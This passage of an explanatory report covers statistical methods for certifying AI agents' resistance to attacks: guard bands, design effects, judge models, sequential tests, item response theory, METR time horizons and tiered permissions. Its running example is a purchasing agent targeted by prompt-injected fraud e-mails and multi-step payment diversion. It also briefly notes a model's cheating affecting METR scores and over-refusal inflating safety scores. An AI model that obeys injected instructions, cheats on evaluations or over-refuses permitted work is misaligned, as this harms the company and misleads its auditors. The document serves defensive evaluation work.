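*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows this for factories. Manufacturers often approve a production process if an index of how comfortably it stays within specification reaches 1.33, and they typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 parts. When the true index is exactly 1.33, measuring more parts doesn't help, because the chance of approval tends to 50 percent as the sample grows. More parts do narrow the range of true values for which the verdict is unreliable, but halving that range takes four times as many parts.

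The purchasing test behaves in much the same way. If A passes every agent with at most ten failures in 200 episodes, an observed failure rate of 5 percent or less, an agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent passes 58 percent of the time. An agent with a true rate of 7 percent still passes about one time in six.

Other fields allow for measurement error with a guard band, a gap between the tolerable limit and the pass mark. The standard reference is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on deciding whether an item meets its specification when the measurement is uncertain. A pass mark stricter than the limit protects the buyer, because items that measure only just within the limit fail, while a more lenient one gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. A safety certificate should use the stricter pass mark.

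Requiring the upper confidence bound to stay under the limit automatically creates a guard band. For 200 episodes and a limit of 5 percent, the bound stays under the limit with up to four failures, so the pass mark is 2 percent and the guard band is 3 percentage points wide. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent now passes only 2.6 percent of the time. The rule also produces many false fails, since an agent with a true rate of 3 percent passes only 28 percent of the time.

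Calling all those agents failures would be misleading, because the test has not shown that they are over the limit. It makes more sense to have a third verdict, "undecided". A passes the agent if the upper bound is at or below the limit, fails it if the corresponding lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise reports that the test cannot tell. At 95 percent confidence on each side, the verdicts are:

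| Test | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 episodes, 5% limit | 0–4 failures | 5–15 | 16 or more |
| 300 episodes, 1% limit | 0 failures | 1–6 | 7 or more |

The purchasing agent failed six of 200 episodes, which puts it in the undecided range. For the company, the immediate result is the same as a fail, because the agent gets no certificate. The difference matters to the vendor because an agent that fails needs new safeguards, while an undecided one may only need a longer test.

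A pass mark may need to cover variation between models trained from the same design, as well as sampling error. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested phone software that locates people in mines from the local magnetic field. Training the same design repeatedly gave models of very different quality, so they based the decision to deploy on the 5 percent quantile, the level that only one model in 20 falls below. One design passed easily on its average, but its 5 percent quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. A company that installs 20 separately configured copies of a purchasing agent should likewise worry about the worst one.

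### Repeated runs of the same task

All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. GS and colleagues could ensure this by giving the simulator a fresh random start each time. An auditor who runs each task several times cannot ensure it, because an agent that falls for a particular e-mail once is likely to fall for it again.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If A runs each task m times and the correlation between two runs of the same task is ρ, then

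design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and the number of episodes divided by the design effect gives the effective number. Suppose A gets its 300 episodes by running 30 tasks ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, and the 300 episodes count as about 55. If none of them is a failure, the upper bound is 5.3 percent instead of 0.99 percent. Running the same 30 tasks more often hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 30/0.5, or 60. A needs more tasks.

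The correlation matters because the certificate is about e-mails the agent has not seen. If A only wanted to know how often the agent fails on these 30 tasks, all 300 episodes would count as independent observations.

In the purchasing example, the pattern of failures therefore affects A's result as well as B's. When the six failures fall in six different tasks, they show no sign of clustering, so the 200 episodes can reasonably count in full. When five of the six come from one task, the estimated correlation is about 0.83. The 200 episodes then count as about 46, and the upper bound rises from 5.8 percent to roughly 11 percent. B would pass the agent only in this second case, although the evidence is weaker.

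If the agent never fails, A cannot estimate the correlation between failures. A could use an estimate from earlier tests of similar agents. The more cautious option is to count each task once, however often A ran it, which gives a bound of 9.5 percent for 30 tasks without a failure.

Correlations as high as 0.5 are common. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly success and failure cluster by task in seven collections of agent runs. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of them, and the seventh had only seven tasks. The largest design effect was 17.6, for command-line tasks, where 520 runs of 13 tasks carried about as much information as 30 independent runs. These figures are for task completion, and clustering may differ for attacks, but an auditor who assumes a correlation of zero needs evidence for it.

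### Letting a model do the grading

Thousands of runs are too many for people to read, so auditors want a judge model to do at least some of the reading. Gan and colleagues looked for the share of runs a judge could decide alone while keeping its error rate on those runs within a set limit. Their judge scores each run on how likely the agent is to have completed its task. Runs below a threshold count as failures automatically, and people read the rest.

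The usual way to choose the threshold is to compute an upper bound on the judge's errors as if all runs were independent. On 512 runs of 32 simple web tasks, with an error budget of 20 percent, this method let the judge decide 98 percent of the runs. When the researchers drew new samples of whole tasks from the same data, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5 percent of the samples, though the method was supposed to keep this to 5 percent.

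Their alternative, TaskBoot, uses such samples of whole tasks to choose the threshold. It accepts a threshold only if the error rate stays within budget in nearly all of the samples, and it corrects for trying 40 thresholds. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, it broke its guarantee in at most 1 percent of trials. There is no proof that it always works with so few tasks. Stricter methods do come with a proof, but they don't let the judge decide anything. The evidence against the usual method is weaker than the 17.5 percent figure suggests, because that method clearly failed on only one real collection and held up in the simulations.

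With an error budget of 10 percent, TaskBoot let a small judge that the researchers had trained decide 58.5 percent of runs on live websites and 29.7 percent of runs in which agents used tools to serve customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that costs about 100 times as much per decision, decided 70.4 percent of the website runs and none of the tool-use runs. A judge that works in one setting therefore needs a new check before it is used in another.

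Auditor A could not copy the 10 percent budget. Only about 3 percent of episodes in the purchasing test are failures, so a judge that declared every episode safe would be wrong about 3 percent of the time and stay within budget while missing every fraud. The budget for wrongly cleared episodes has to be far below the tolerable limit, perhaps 0.5 percent. By the zero-failure rule, A would then need people to check 598 independent episodes that the judge had cleared and find no mistakes. Gan and colleagues also found that their method rarely allowed a judge to approve runs automatically, as opposed to rejecting them. A judge might therefore help an auditor more with confirming obvious failures than with clearing episodes, which is most of the work.

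### Stopping when the result looks good

Running more episodes is the natural next step after an undecided verdict, but the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds if A keeps testing until the result is good enough.

Suppose the limit is 1 percent and A plans to run 299 episodes with no failures allowed. One failure occurs, so A extends the test to 473 episodes, where the table allows one failure. If there is a second, A continues to 628, where the same calculation allows two, and so on up to 1,049 episodes and five failures. Each of these six rules, used alone, passes an agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent at most 5 percent of the time. Used one after another, they pass it about 13 percent of the time, because the agent has six chances to pass by luck. If A kept extending the test indefinitely, such an agent would almost certainly pass eventually.

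One fix is to decide in advance when to look at the results and split the 5 percent between those looks. With five planned looks, A could require 99 percent confidence at each. A clean record would then have to cover 459 episodes instead of 299.

A sequential test lets A look after every episode. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well the results so far fit two failure rates. A might choose 0.2 percent for a clearly good agent and 1 percent for one at the limit. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each episode:

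- After a clean episode, A multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
- After a failure, A multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20. For an agent with a true rate of 1 percent or more, the ratio does not grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often A checks. An agent with a clean record passes after 373 episodes, and each failure adds about 200 more. A can also fail the agent when the ratio drops to 1/20, which happens if the agent fails twice in the first 29 episodes. A true rate of 0.5 percent lies between the two reference rates, and the ratio for such an agent can stay between 1/20 and 20 for hundreds of episodes. A should therefore set a maximum number of episodes beforehand and report "undecided" if the test reaches it. Each episode should also use a new task, because repeated runs of the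 same task would break the one-in-20 guarantee too.

GS and colleagues recommend adding episodes only as long as a pass still looks possible. Stopping early on an agent that looks unable to pass is harmless, because it cannot produce a false pass. However, their bound does not cover passing an agent as soon as the results look favourable, because it assumes that the auditor fixed the number of episodes in advance.

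### Frauds that take several steps

Some frauds only work if the attacker succeeds at several steps. To divert a large payment, he might have to get the agent to register a new supplier, enter its bank details, raise an order and release the money. An agent may never complete every step in a test, in which case the auditor learns little about how close it came. The auditor can learn more by testing each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier steps have already happened.

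In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a test can certify if the agent never completes any of the steps. Their example has four steps and ten runs of each, so 40 runs without a success. They asked how many attempts (single tries at one step) an attacker could make before his chance of completing the whole sequence might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

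The number of attempts the test covers depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the four steps are equally hard, 40 clean runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8 percent per step, because at that rate the chance of 40 clean runs is (1 − 0.088)^40, or about 2.5 percent. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, he needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of about 6 in 100,000 at that rate, and the test covers 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.) If he keeps his progress after a failure, he needs only four successes in total across all his attempts, and the same 40 runs cover only ten attempts.

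For the purchasing agent, the smaller number is more realistic because a fraudulent supplier that the agent registers on Monday is still in the system on Tuesday. The company could change this by deleting new supplier records whenever a later step fails, which might help more than additional testing. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an auditor would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures reset all progress and about 16 million if they don't.

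Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no easier to fool in real use than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how the assumption can fail when attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose the agent either trusts a certain attacker completely, with probability 5 percent, or not at all. Testing two steps separately would give the attacker a 5 percent success rate at each, and multiplying these gives 0.25 percent for both. The true figure is 5 percent, because an agent that believes the attacker at the first step also believes him at the second. Trust of this kind seems quite likely in a long e-mail exchange, and an attacker who learns from each refusal would also break the assumption. A should therefore also run some frauds from start to finish.

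### Passing by comparison

If the limit comes from a comparison with clerks or with another agent, A has to estimate two failure rates, and the gap between them may be small. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by calculating how many runs it takes to certify the best way to handle an agent that gets stuck in the middle of a task. The software around the agent can have it try again, have it verify its work so far, or hand the task to another agent.

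In simulations with a gap of 40 percentage points, Xu and colleagues' rule certified the best option 40.5 percent of the time with 64 runs per option and 97.9 percent of the time with 128. With a gap of 6 points, it did so less than 0.1 percent of the time, even with 512 runs per option. It never certified a wrong option. Xu and colleagues also prove that no method with a controlled error rate can reliably certify an exact tie, however many runs it uses. An auditor can therefore certify that an agent is no more than, say, one percentage point worse than a clerk, but not that it is exactly as safe.

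Their rule is more conservative than a safety auditor needs. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any success rate and does not account for rare events varying less. Suppose the clerks fall for 5 percent of attacks and the agent for 3 percent. By their formula, A would need about 22,000 episodes each for the clerks and the agent to certify the difference at 95 percent confidence. With about 1,200 episodes each, an ordinary test for two proportions would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is still six times the size of A's original test, and few companies would send their clerks that many fraudulent invoices.

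A consistent ranking is easier to obtain, but it doesn't show whether any of the agents is safe enough to pass. Xu and colleagues ran three versions of GPT-5.6 from 12 points at which an agent had already failed, trying each recovery option eight times. For one version, two sets of runs agreed on the best option, or on a tie for best, 85 percent of the time, yet the chosen option worked only 1.4 percent of the time. The runs agreed because every option had failed. Similarly, a purchasing agent could rank as the safest of five in every repeat of a test and still pay half the fraudsters who write to it.

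## Building a continuous score

At a 5 percent limit, an agent with no failures in 200 episodes and an agent with four both pass, but the second would lose its certificate with one more bad order. A score shows how far each agent is from the pass mark. It lets the company track an agent between versions, because if an update takes the agent from no failures to four, the score changes even though the certificate stays the same. A score can also be reported with its uncertainty. An agent with no failures passes after either 200 or 2,000 episodes, but the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5 percent after 200 and 0.15 percent after 2,000.

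The simplest score is the failure rate. Auditors can also average several rates into a composite, or infer an underlying ability from the pattern of successes and failures, as exam boards do.

### Failure rates

The purchasing agent paid the attacker in six of 200 episodes. A pass needs only an upper bound on that rate, but a score should have a lower bound too. If the episodes are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is 1.1 to 6.4 percent.

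Suppose the vendor releases a new version, which fails in three of 200 episodes. Halving the observed failure rate is weak evidence that the new version is safer. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop from 3 to 1.5 percent, A would need about 1,500 episodes with each version.

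A rate also can't distinguish between agents that score at the same end of its scale. Two agents that resist every attack in the suite tie at zero, even if one would fall for one attack in 500 in real use and the other for one in 50,000. Agents that fail every task in a very hard suite tie at 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that capability benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Auditor A can add harder attacks to distinguish between the agents, but then this year's 3 percent is no longer comparable to last year's.

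### Weighted composites

Ruan's proposal groups the tests into four types of threat, so A may get four rates for each agent. The table shows invented results for three agents, given as the percentage of attacks each one resisted, and four ways of combining each agent's rates.

| | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | 98 | 88 | 55 |
| Hostile input to its reasoning | 80 | 91 | 99 |
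| Requests outside its remit | 84 | 90 | 99 |
| Attempts to change its persona | 82 | 89 | 99 |
| Mean, equal weights | 86.0 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Mean, 70% weight on injected text | 93.2 | 88.6 | 68.2 |
| Geometric mean | 85.7 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Quadratic mean | 86.3 | 89.5 | 90.0 |

Q scores higher than P when the categories are weighted equally. If injected text gets 70 percent of the weight, which a company worried about fraud could easily defend, P scores higher. The order flips when that weight passes 44 percent. The right weight depends on what each kind of failure would cost the buyer, so more testing can't settle whether it should be 40 or 50 percent. An auditor who publishes a composite score should therefore also publish the category scores and the range of weights over which the ranking holds.

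Agent R is a worse problem because it follows nearly half of all injected instructions, yet ranks above P on the equally weighted arithmetic mean. Its three excellent scores make up for one terrible one. The geometric mean (multiply the four scores and take the fourth root) is meant to punish low scores, but it leaves R only 0.2 points behind P. The quadratic mean (the square root of the average squared score) rewards high scores and puts R first, which makes it hard to justify for a safety certificate. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) lists all three means as options for combining accuracy, robustness and explainability into one "compliance score". Reporting each agent's lowest category score next to its mean would expose R, and a gate on injected text would stop it.

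A composite also needs an interval, which is easy to get wrong if the same episodes supply several of its components. An unusually easy batch of e-mails may then raise all the components together. If the p components contribute equally to the uncertainty and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the correct interval is wider than one that assumes independence by a factor of

√(1 + (p − 1) × ρ)

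This is the square root of the design effect for repeated runs, with components in place of runs. For four components and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.48.

In simulations by Sokolov and colleagues, 95 percent intervals that ignored the correlation contained the true composite between 80.2 and 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. Coverage can exceed 95 percent because negative correlations make such intervals too wide. An auditor can correct for this by drawing test cases at random with replacement, recomputing every component on the same draw, and repeating the process a couple of thousand times. Intervals built that way contained the true value 94.1 to 97.1 percent of the time. An auditor who uses separate tasks for each category mostly avoids the problem.

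### Item response theory

Failure rates and composites both depend on which attacks the suite contains. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each test-taker. This lets an exam board compare pupils who sat different papers. In the two-parameter logistic version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

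- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty, which is the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time.
- a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point.

For the purchasing agent, success means resisting an attack. Suppose its ability is 1.5 and the attack has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. Then a(θ − b) = 2(1.5 − 0.5) = 2, and e^(−2) is about 0.135, so the agent resists with probability 1/1.135, or 88 percent. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probability would be 62 percent. An agent with an ability of 0.5 would resist either attack half the time, so the attack with a discrimination of 2 separates the two agents much better.

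Nobody observes these numbers directly, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain all the results at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and that multiplying them all by a constant can be cancelled out by dividing a by the same constant. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the average model an ability of 0. Conventions for discrimination also differ. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702 in their formula and Land and Bikel do not, so a discrimination of 1 in Takayama and Shimizu's paper describes the same curve as about 1.7 in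 Land and Bikel's.

The resulting ability is still a kind of weighted composite. As Takayama and Shimizu show, it depends on the test-taker's average success weighted by discrimination, so the weights come from fitting the model instead of from a committee. In their analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, 121 of the 270 questions in high school mathematics had a discrimination of zero and thus no influence on the ability score. This is awkward for safety because an attack gets more weight if it sorts the agents well, regardless of how much damage it does. An attack that could cost the company $2 million will have little effect on the score if nearly every agent resists it.

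The method can also find broken tasks. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones. According to a review by other strong models, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. Auditor A could use the same check to find an honest change of bank details that was mislabeled as fraud.

### A few dozen related test-takers

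An exam board can calibrate its questions on thousands of pupils, while an auditor may have only 40 agents, many of which run on the same few models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the task estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models. They fitted this pattern for 100 models or more. If it also holds for fewer, 40 models would give errors five times as large as 1,000 would. Running each of the 40 a hundred times makes its results less noisy but doesn't increase the number of distinct models.

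In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 12 models and 41,871 questions. Their four-parameter formula adds a rate of lucky guesses and a ceiling on success, so they had to estimate four numbers about each question from 12 right-or-wrong answers. Their neural network helps by sharing information between questions, and it ranked the 12 models identically on two halves of the test data. The estimates for individual questions were less stable, with a correlation of 0.74 between the original difficulties and those from refitting the statistical model on half of the questions.

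The usual error formulas also treat the test-takers as independent, but a model and its fine-tuned copy are not. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. Shared origins can still distort the scores. Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average results could receive different ability estimates, and that many of the outliers were derived from Mistral's models. Suppose one family of models is especially vulnerable to a certain attack in a safety test. The attack will look difficult to resist if that family makes up half of the panel, and easy if it makes up a tenth.

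Another questionable assumption is that the tasks cover the range of abilities. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. Many fitting methods also assume that abilities follow a bell curve, which the researchers doubt is true of language models.

A task measures ability most precisely when the test-taker succeeds about half the time. In the two-parameter model, each task contributes a² × P × (1 − P) to the total information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. The same suite of attacks therefore measures an agent less precisely as the agent gets safer. With 40 attacks that each have a discrimination of 1, the standard error is 0.32 for an agent that resists each attack with probability 50 percent, and 0.93 for one that resists each with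 probability 97 percent, like the purchasing agent.

Safety tests are especially likely to include questions that every model answers the same way. Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, or 8 percent, because every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these were questions that all the models got right, and a large share were safety questions. Dropping them makes sense for ranking models, because they cannot help with that. An auditor should still keep them in the certificate's test, because a buyer needs to know if an agent fails where all the others succeed.

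### METR's time horizon

One way around the shortage of test-takers is to measure difficulty without them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's 50 percent time horizon, uses the time that a task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its successes. If t is the human time for a task, h the model's time horizon and s the steepness of its curve, the fitted probability of success is

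P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

This is the earlier logistic formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the steepness is a property of the model here and of the task in item response theory.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 12 hours. These figures describe the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

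The scale becomes unreliable at the top. When METR (2026) released the current suite, it conceded that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the newest models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The June results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even less reliable, ranging from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating.

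The shape of the curve can also produce odd results, because failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve may cross 50 percent later. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its time horizon by about a quarter. It would be hard to explain to a vendor that an agent's safety score got worse because the agent made fewer mistakes.

The 50 percent threshold is also far too low for an agent that makes payments. If GPT-5's curve had a steepness of 1, its 80 percent horizon would be 34 minutes and its 99 percent horizon less than a minute and a half. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An auditor could build a similar scale for safety by measuring how long a human expert needs to devise each attack. But with a tolerable limit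 of 1 percent, the company would want the 99 percent point, where the curve is hardest to estimate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the statistical model behind it, and Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the two-parameter formula but treats a whole benchmark as a single task and a model's score on it as the probability of success. The fit starts from a very wide range of possible abilities and difficulties, which the data then narrow. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

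The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, the top four models were:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
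| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals are about six points wide and the four models lie within 1.5 points of each other, so their order is very uncertain. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so one interval spans about five months of progress. The index clearly separates these models from the first version of GPT-4o, which scored 128.8. It is much less precise for weak models far from the two anchors. One small model from 2023 scored 54, with an interval of 33 to 72.

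Epoch AI lists other limits. Specialised models may score low despite being very good at their specialty, and developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. An old model's score can also shift when Epoch adds new models and results, even if the old model's data have not changed. This is acceptable for a research index, but if a certificate relied on such a score, an agent could drop below the pass mark without having changed.

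Epoch AI's rules would also need changing before anyone could use them for a safety index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so an agent that resisted 97 percent of attacks on every suite would not qualify. Epoch also treats any score above 99.9 percent as 99.9 percent. If the company's limit for paying the wrong account is 0.1 percent, every agent that meets it would get the same score on that test.

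### Is safety one scale?

Both METR and Epoch AI use a single number for each model. That works if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others, which Zhou and colleagues consider generally true of capability benchmarks. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

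A single number is harder to justify for safety. The models that resisted every attack in some older injection tests still did harm in more than half of their SABER runs. GPT-5.4 broke fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6 when both ran in OpenClaw, but more when each ran in its own developer's harness. A scale that gave each model a single safety score would rank these two wrongly in one of those setups.

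Over-refusal is a further difficulty, because if the suite contains mostly attacks, the fitted "safety" score may reflect little more than a tendency to refuse. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the general principle of measurement invariance, which is that a test should measure the same thing in the same way in every group that takes it. A refusal test may violate this principle by measuring judgement in one agent and excessive caution in another.

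An auditor can check whether one scale is enough by estimating each agent's ability from some categories of attack and using that estimate to predict the results in the others. The auditor can also measure how much of the variation between agents a single component explains. When Takayama and Shimizu did this for MMLU, one component dominated more clearly in high school psychology than in abstract algebra. With only a few dozen related agents, neither check is very powerful. Until there is better evidence, auditors should publish a separate score for each type of threat.

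### What the units allow

Suppose one agent resists 80 percent of attacks and another resists 70 percent. Whether that gap should be treated as equal to the gap between 40 and 30 percent depends on what the company wants to know.

| Percentages resisted | Extra failures per 100 attacks | Ratio of failures | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 70 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 40 and 30 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
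| 99 and 89 | 10 | 11 | 2.50 |

A logistic model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. On this scale, the last of the three gaps is nearly five times as large as the first, but all three cost the same for a company that expects 100 attacks a year with similar losses.

Statisticians distinguish scales by which of these comparisons they support. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order. On an interval scale, such as calendar dates, equal gaps mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as money, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. A failure rate, measured as failures per attack, is on a ratio scale, so an agent with a rate of 2 percent fails twice as often as one with 1 percent, at least on attacks like those in the suite. It does not follow that the first agent is "half as safe", because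 no one has defined a unit of safety.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the logistic curve that Epoch chose. If Epoch replaced every ability and difficulty with its exponential and rewrote the formula to match, every prediction would stay the same, but steps that are now equal would grow larger towards the top of the scale. METR's time horizon already has this exponential form because it expresses ability in hours rather than the logarithm of hours. When Epoch launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

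The two scales can therefore give very different impressions of the same models. Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5 on the ECI, a modest gain given that the best models improve by 14 points a year. Its time horizon, however, rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, an increase larger than all earlier progress combined. Both scales rank Opus 4.6 higher, but the benchmark results alone cannot establish which scale measures the distance between the models correctly. Ability scores on a safety test have the same limitation. If two agents' intervals are far enough apart, the scores support the claim that one agent is safer than the other on those tests, but not that it is twice as safe or that two vendors have made equal progress.

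An auditor can make an ability score more useful by translating it back into expected results, as Epoch AI does with curves that show the expected score on each benchmark. A company buying an agent learns very little from an ability score of 1.5, but it can plan for an agent that would fall for about 12 in every 100 attacks like those the company can read in the test suite.

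## Assigning agents to capability tiers

The company still has to turn the purchasing agent's scores into permissions by assigning the agent to a tier. If the agent has scores on several dimensions, the company can average them and look up the tier for the average, or it can set a gate, a strict minimum, on each dimension. Agent R from the table of composites, which was weak only against injected text, would reach a high tier with averaging but a low one with gates.

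### The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, designs a market in which an agent's test results cap the money it may handle. The design exists only on paper so far, without a simulation or a pilot. It scores agents from 0 to 1 on three dimensions, each with its own test:

- Constraint compliance is whether the agent keeps to its instructions when the text it works from gets shorter. The worst of five degrees of shortening counts.
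- Epistemic robustness is whether it holds on to the facts in a five-turn conversation that includes an invented claim.
- Behavioural alignment is how it responds when someone challenges its position on an ethical dilemma, partly with made-up institutional pressure.

The gate function gives the agent the tier of its weakest dimension:

tier = min( g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), g₃(x₃) )

Here xᵢ is the score on dimension i, and gᵢ(xᵢ) is the highest tier whose cut-off that score reaches. Baxi leaves the cut-offs open. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for tiers 1 to 4 on every dimension, and the purchasing agent gets these results:

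| Dimension | Score | Tier reached |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint compliance | 0.92 | 4 |
| Epistemic robustness | 0.74 | 3 |
| Behavioural alignment | 0.55 | 2 |
| Mean of the three | 0.74 | 3 |

The gate function puts the agent in tier 2 and the mean puts it in tier 3. If the tiers follow Baxi's list of actions, an agent in tier 2 may accept contracts with verified objectives, while one in tier 3 may also negotiate contracts with other parties on its own. Tier 4 adds the right to create and direct sub-agents.

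Each tier also has a budget ceiling, and Baxi proves that an agent's exposure never exceeds it. The proof is short because the market rejects any contract that would take the agent over the ceiling. Exposure includes only the penalties written into those contracts, so a purchasing agent that leaks every supplier's bank details could do far more damage than the ceiling allows for.

The tests need work before money depends on their results. The published formula for epistemic robustness adds the rate at which the agent accepts fabrications, so a gullible agent scores higher. Baxi notes beside the formula that the calculation in practice uses one minus that rate. The behavioural test gives zero to any agent that neither changes its position nor becomes clearly less confident. If tiers were gated on that dimension, an agent that stands firm would end up in the lowest tier, even though the company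 wants it to stand firm when a fraudster invents an order from head office.

### Weighted sums

The argument against averaging is clearest for a single decision, such as whether to release one payment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares two rules for such a decision. One blocks an action if any warning signal fires. The other gives each signal a weight and blocks the action only if the total reaches a threshold.

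Suppose the ordering system gives a weight of 0.45 to changed bank details, 0.30 to an unknown sender and 0.25 to an unusual amount, and blocks a payment when the total reaches 0.6. A payment with only changed bank details scores 0.45 and goes through. A payment with both an unknown sender and an unusual amount scores 0.55 and also goes through. Zabolotnii found a rule of this kind in a software vendor's introductory documentation. The rule quarantines a message when the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, so a message that is 85 percent likely to be asking for login details scores only 0.38 and gets through if nothing else looks wrong.

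Zabolotnii proves that when each on/off signal sometimes fires alone, the two rules agree on every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a higher threshold, the signal with the smallest weight can fire alone without blocking the payment. But when the threshold is low enough for the rules to agree, any one signal blocks the payment, so the weights no longer matter. In the example, the company would have to lower its threshold to 0.25, which would make its score equivalent to three gates.

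Zabolotnii objects that adding up scores for safety conditions lets a condition that the agent meets excuse one that it violates. The proof doesn't cover graded or noisy signals, for which a sum has some use. For example, three mildly suspicious signs may together be better evidence of fraud than any one of them. A company can keep that benefit by refusing a payment if any safety condition fails or if the sum is high, because the sum can then only add refusals.

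### Are the dimensions unrelated?

Baxi also defends gates on statistical grounds, claiming that the three dimensions have correlations below 0.15 with one another, so a high score on one gives no information about the others. Baxi provides no table for this claim and doesn't state the number of models, and the detailed results behind it measure other relationships. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) compares constraint compliance with the accuracy of the same answers, but accuracy is not one of the three dimensions. It finds a correlation of 0.193 over 81 experiments, with a 95 percent interval from −0.025 to 0.396. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) compares epistemic robustness with model size and finds a correlation of 0.083 over nine models, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.68.

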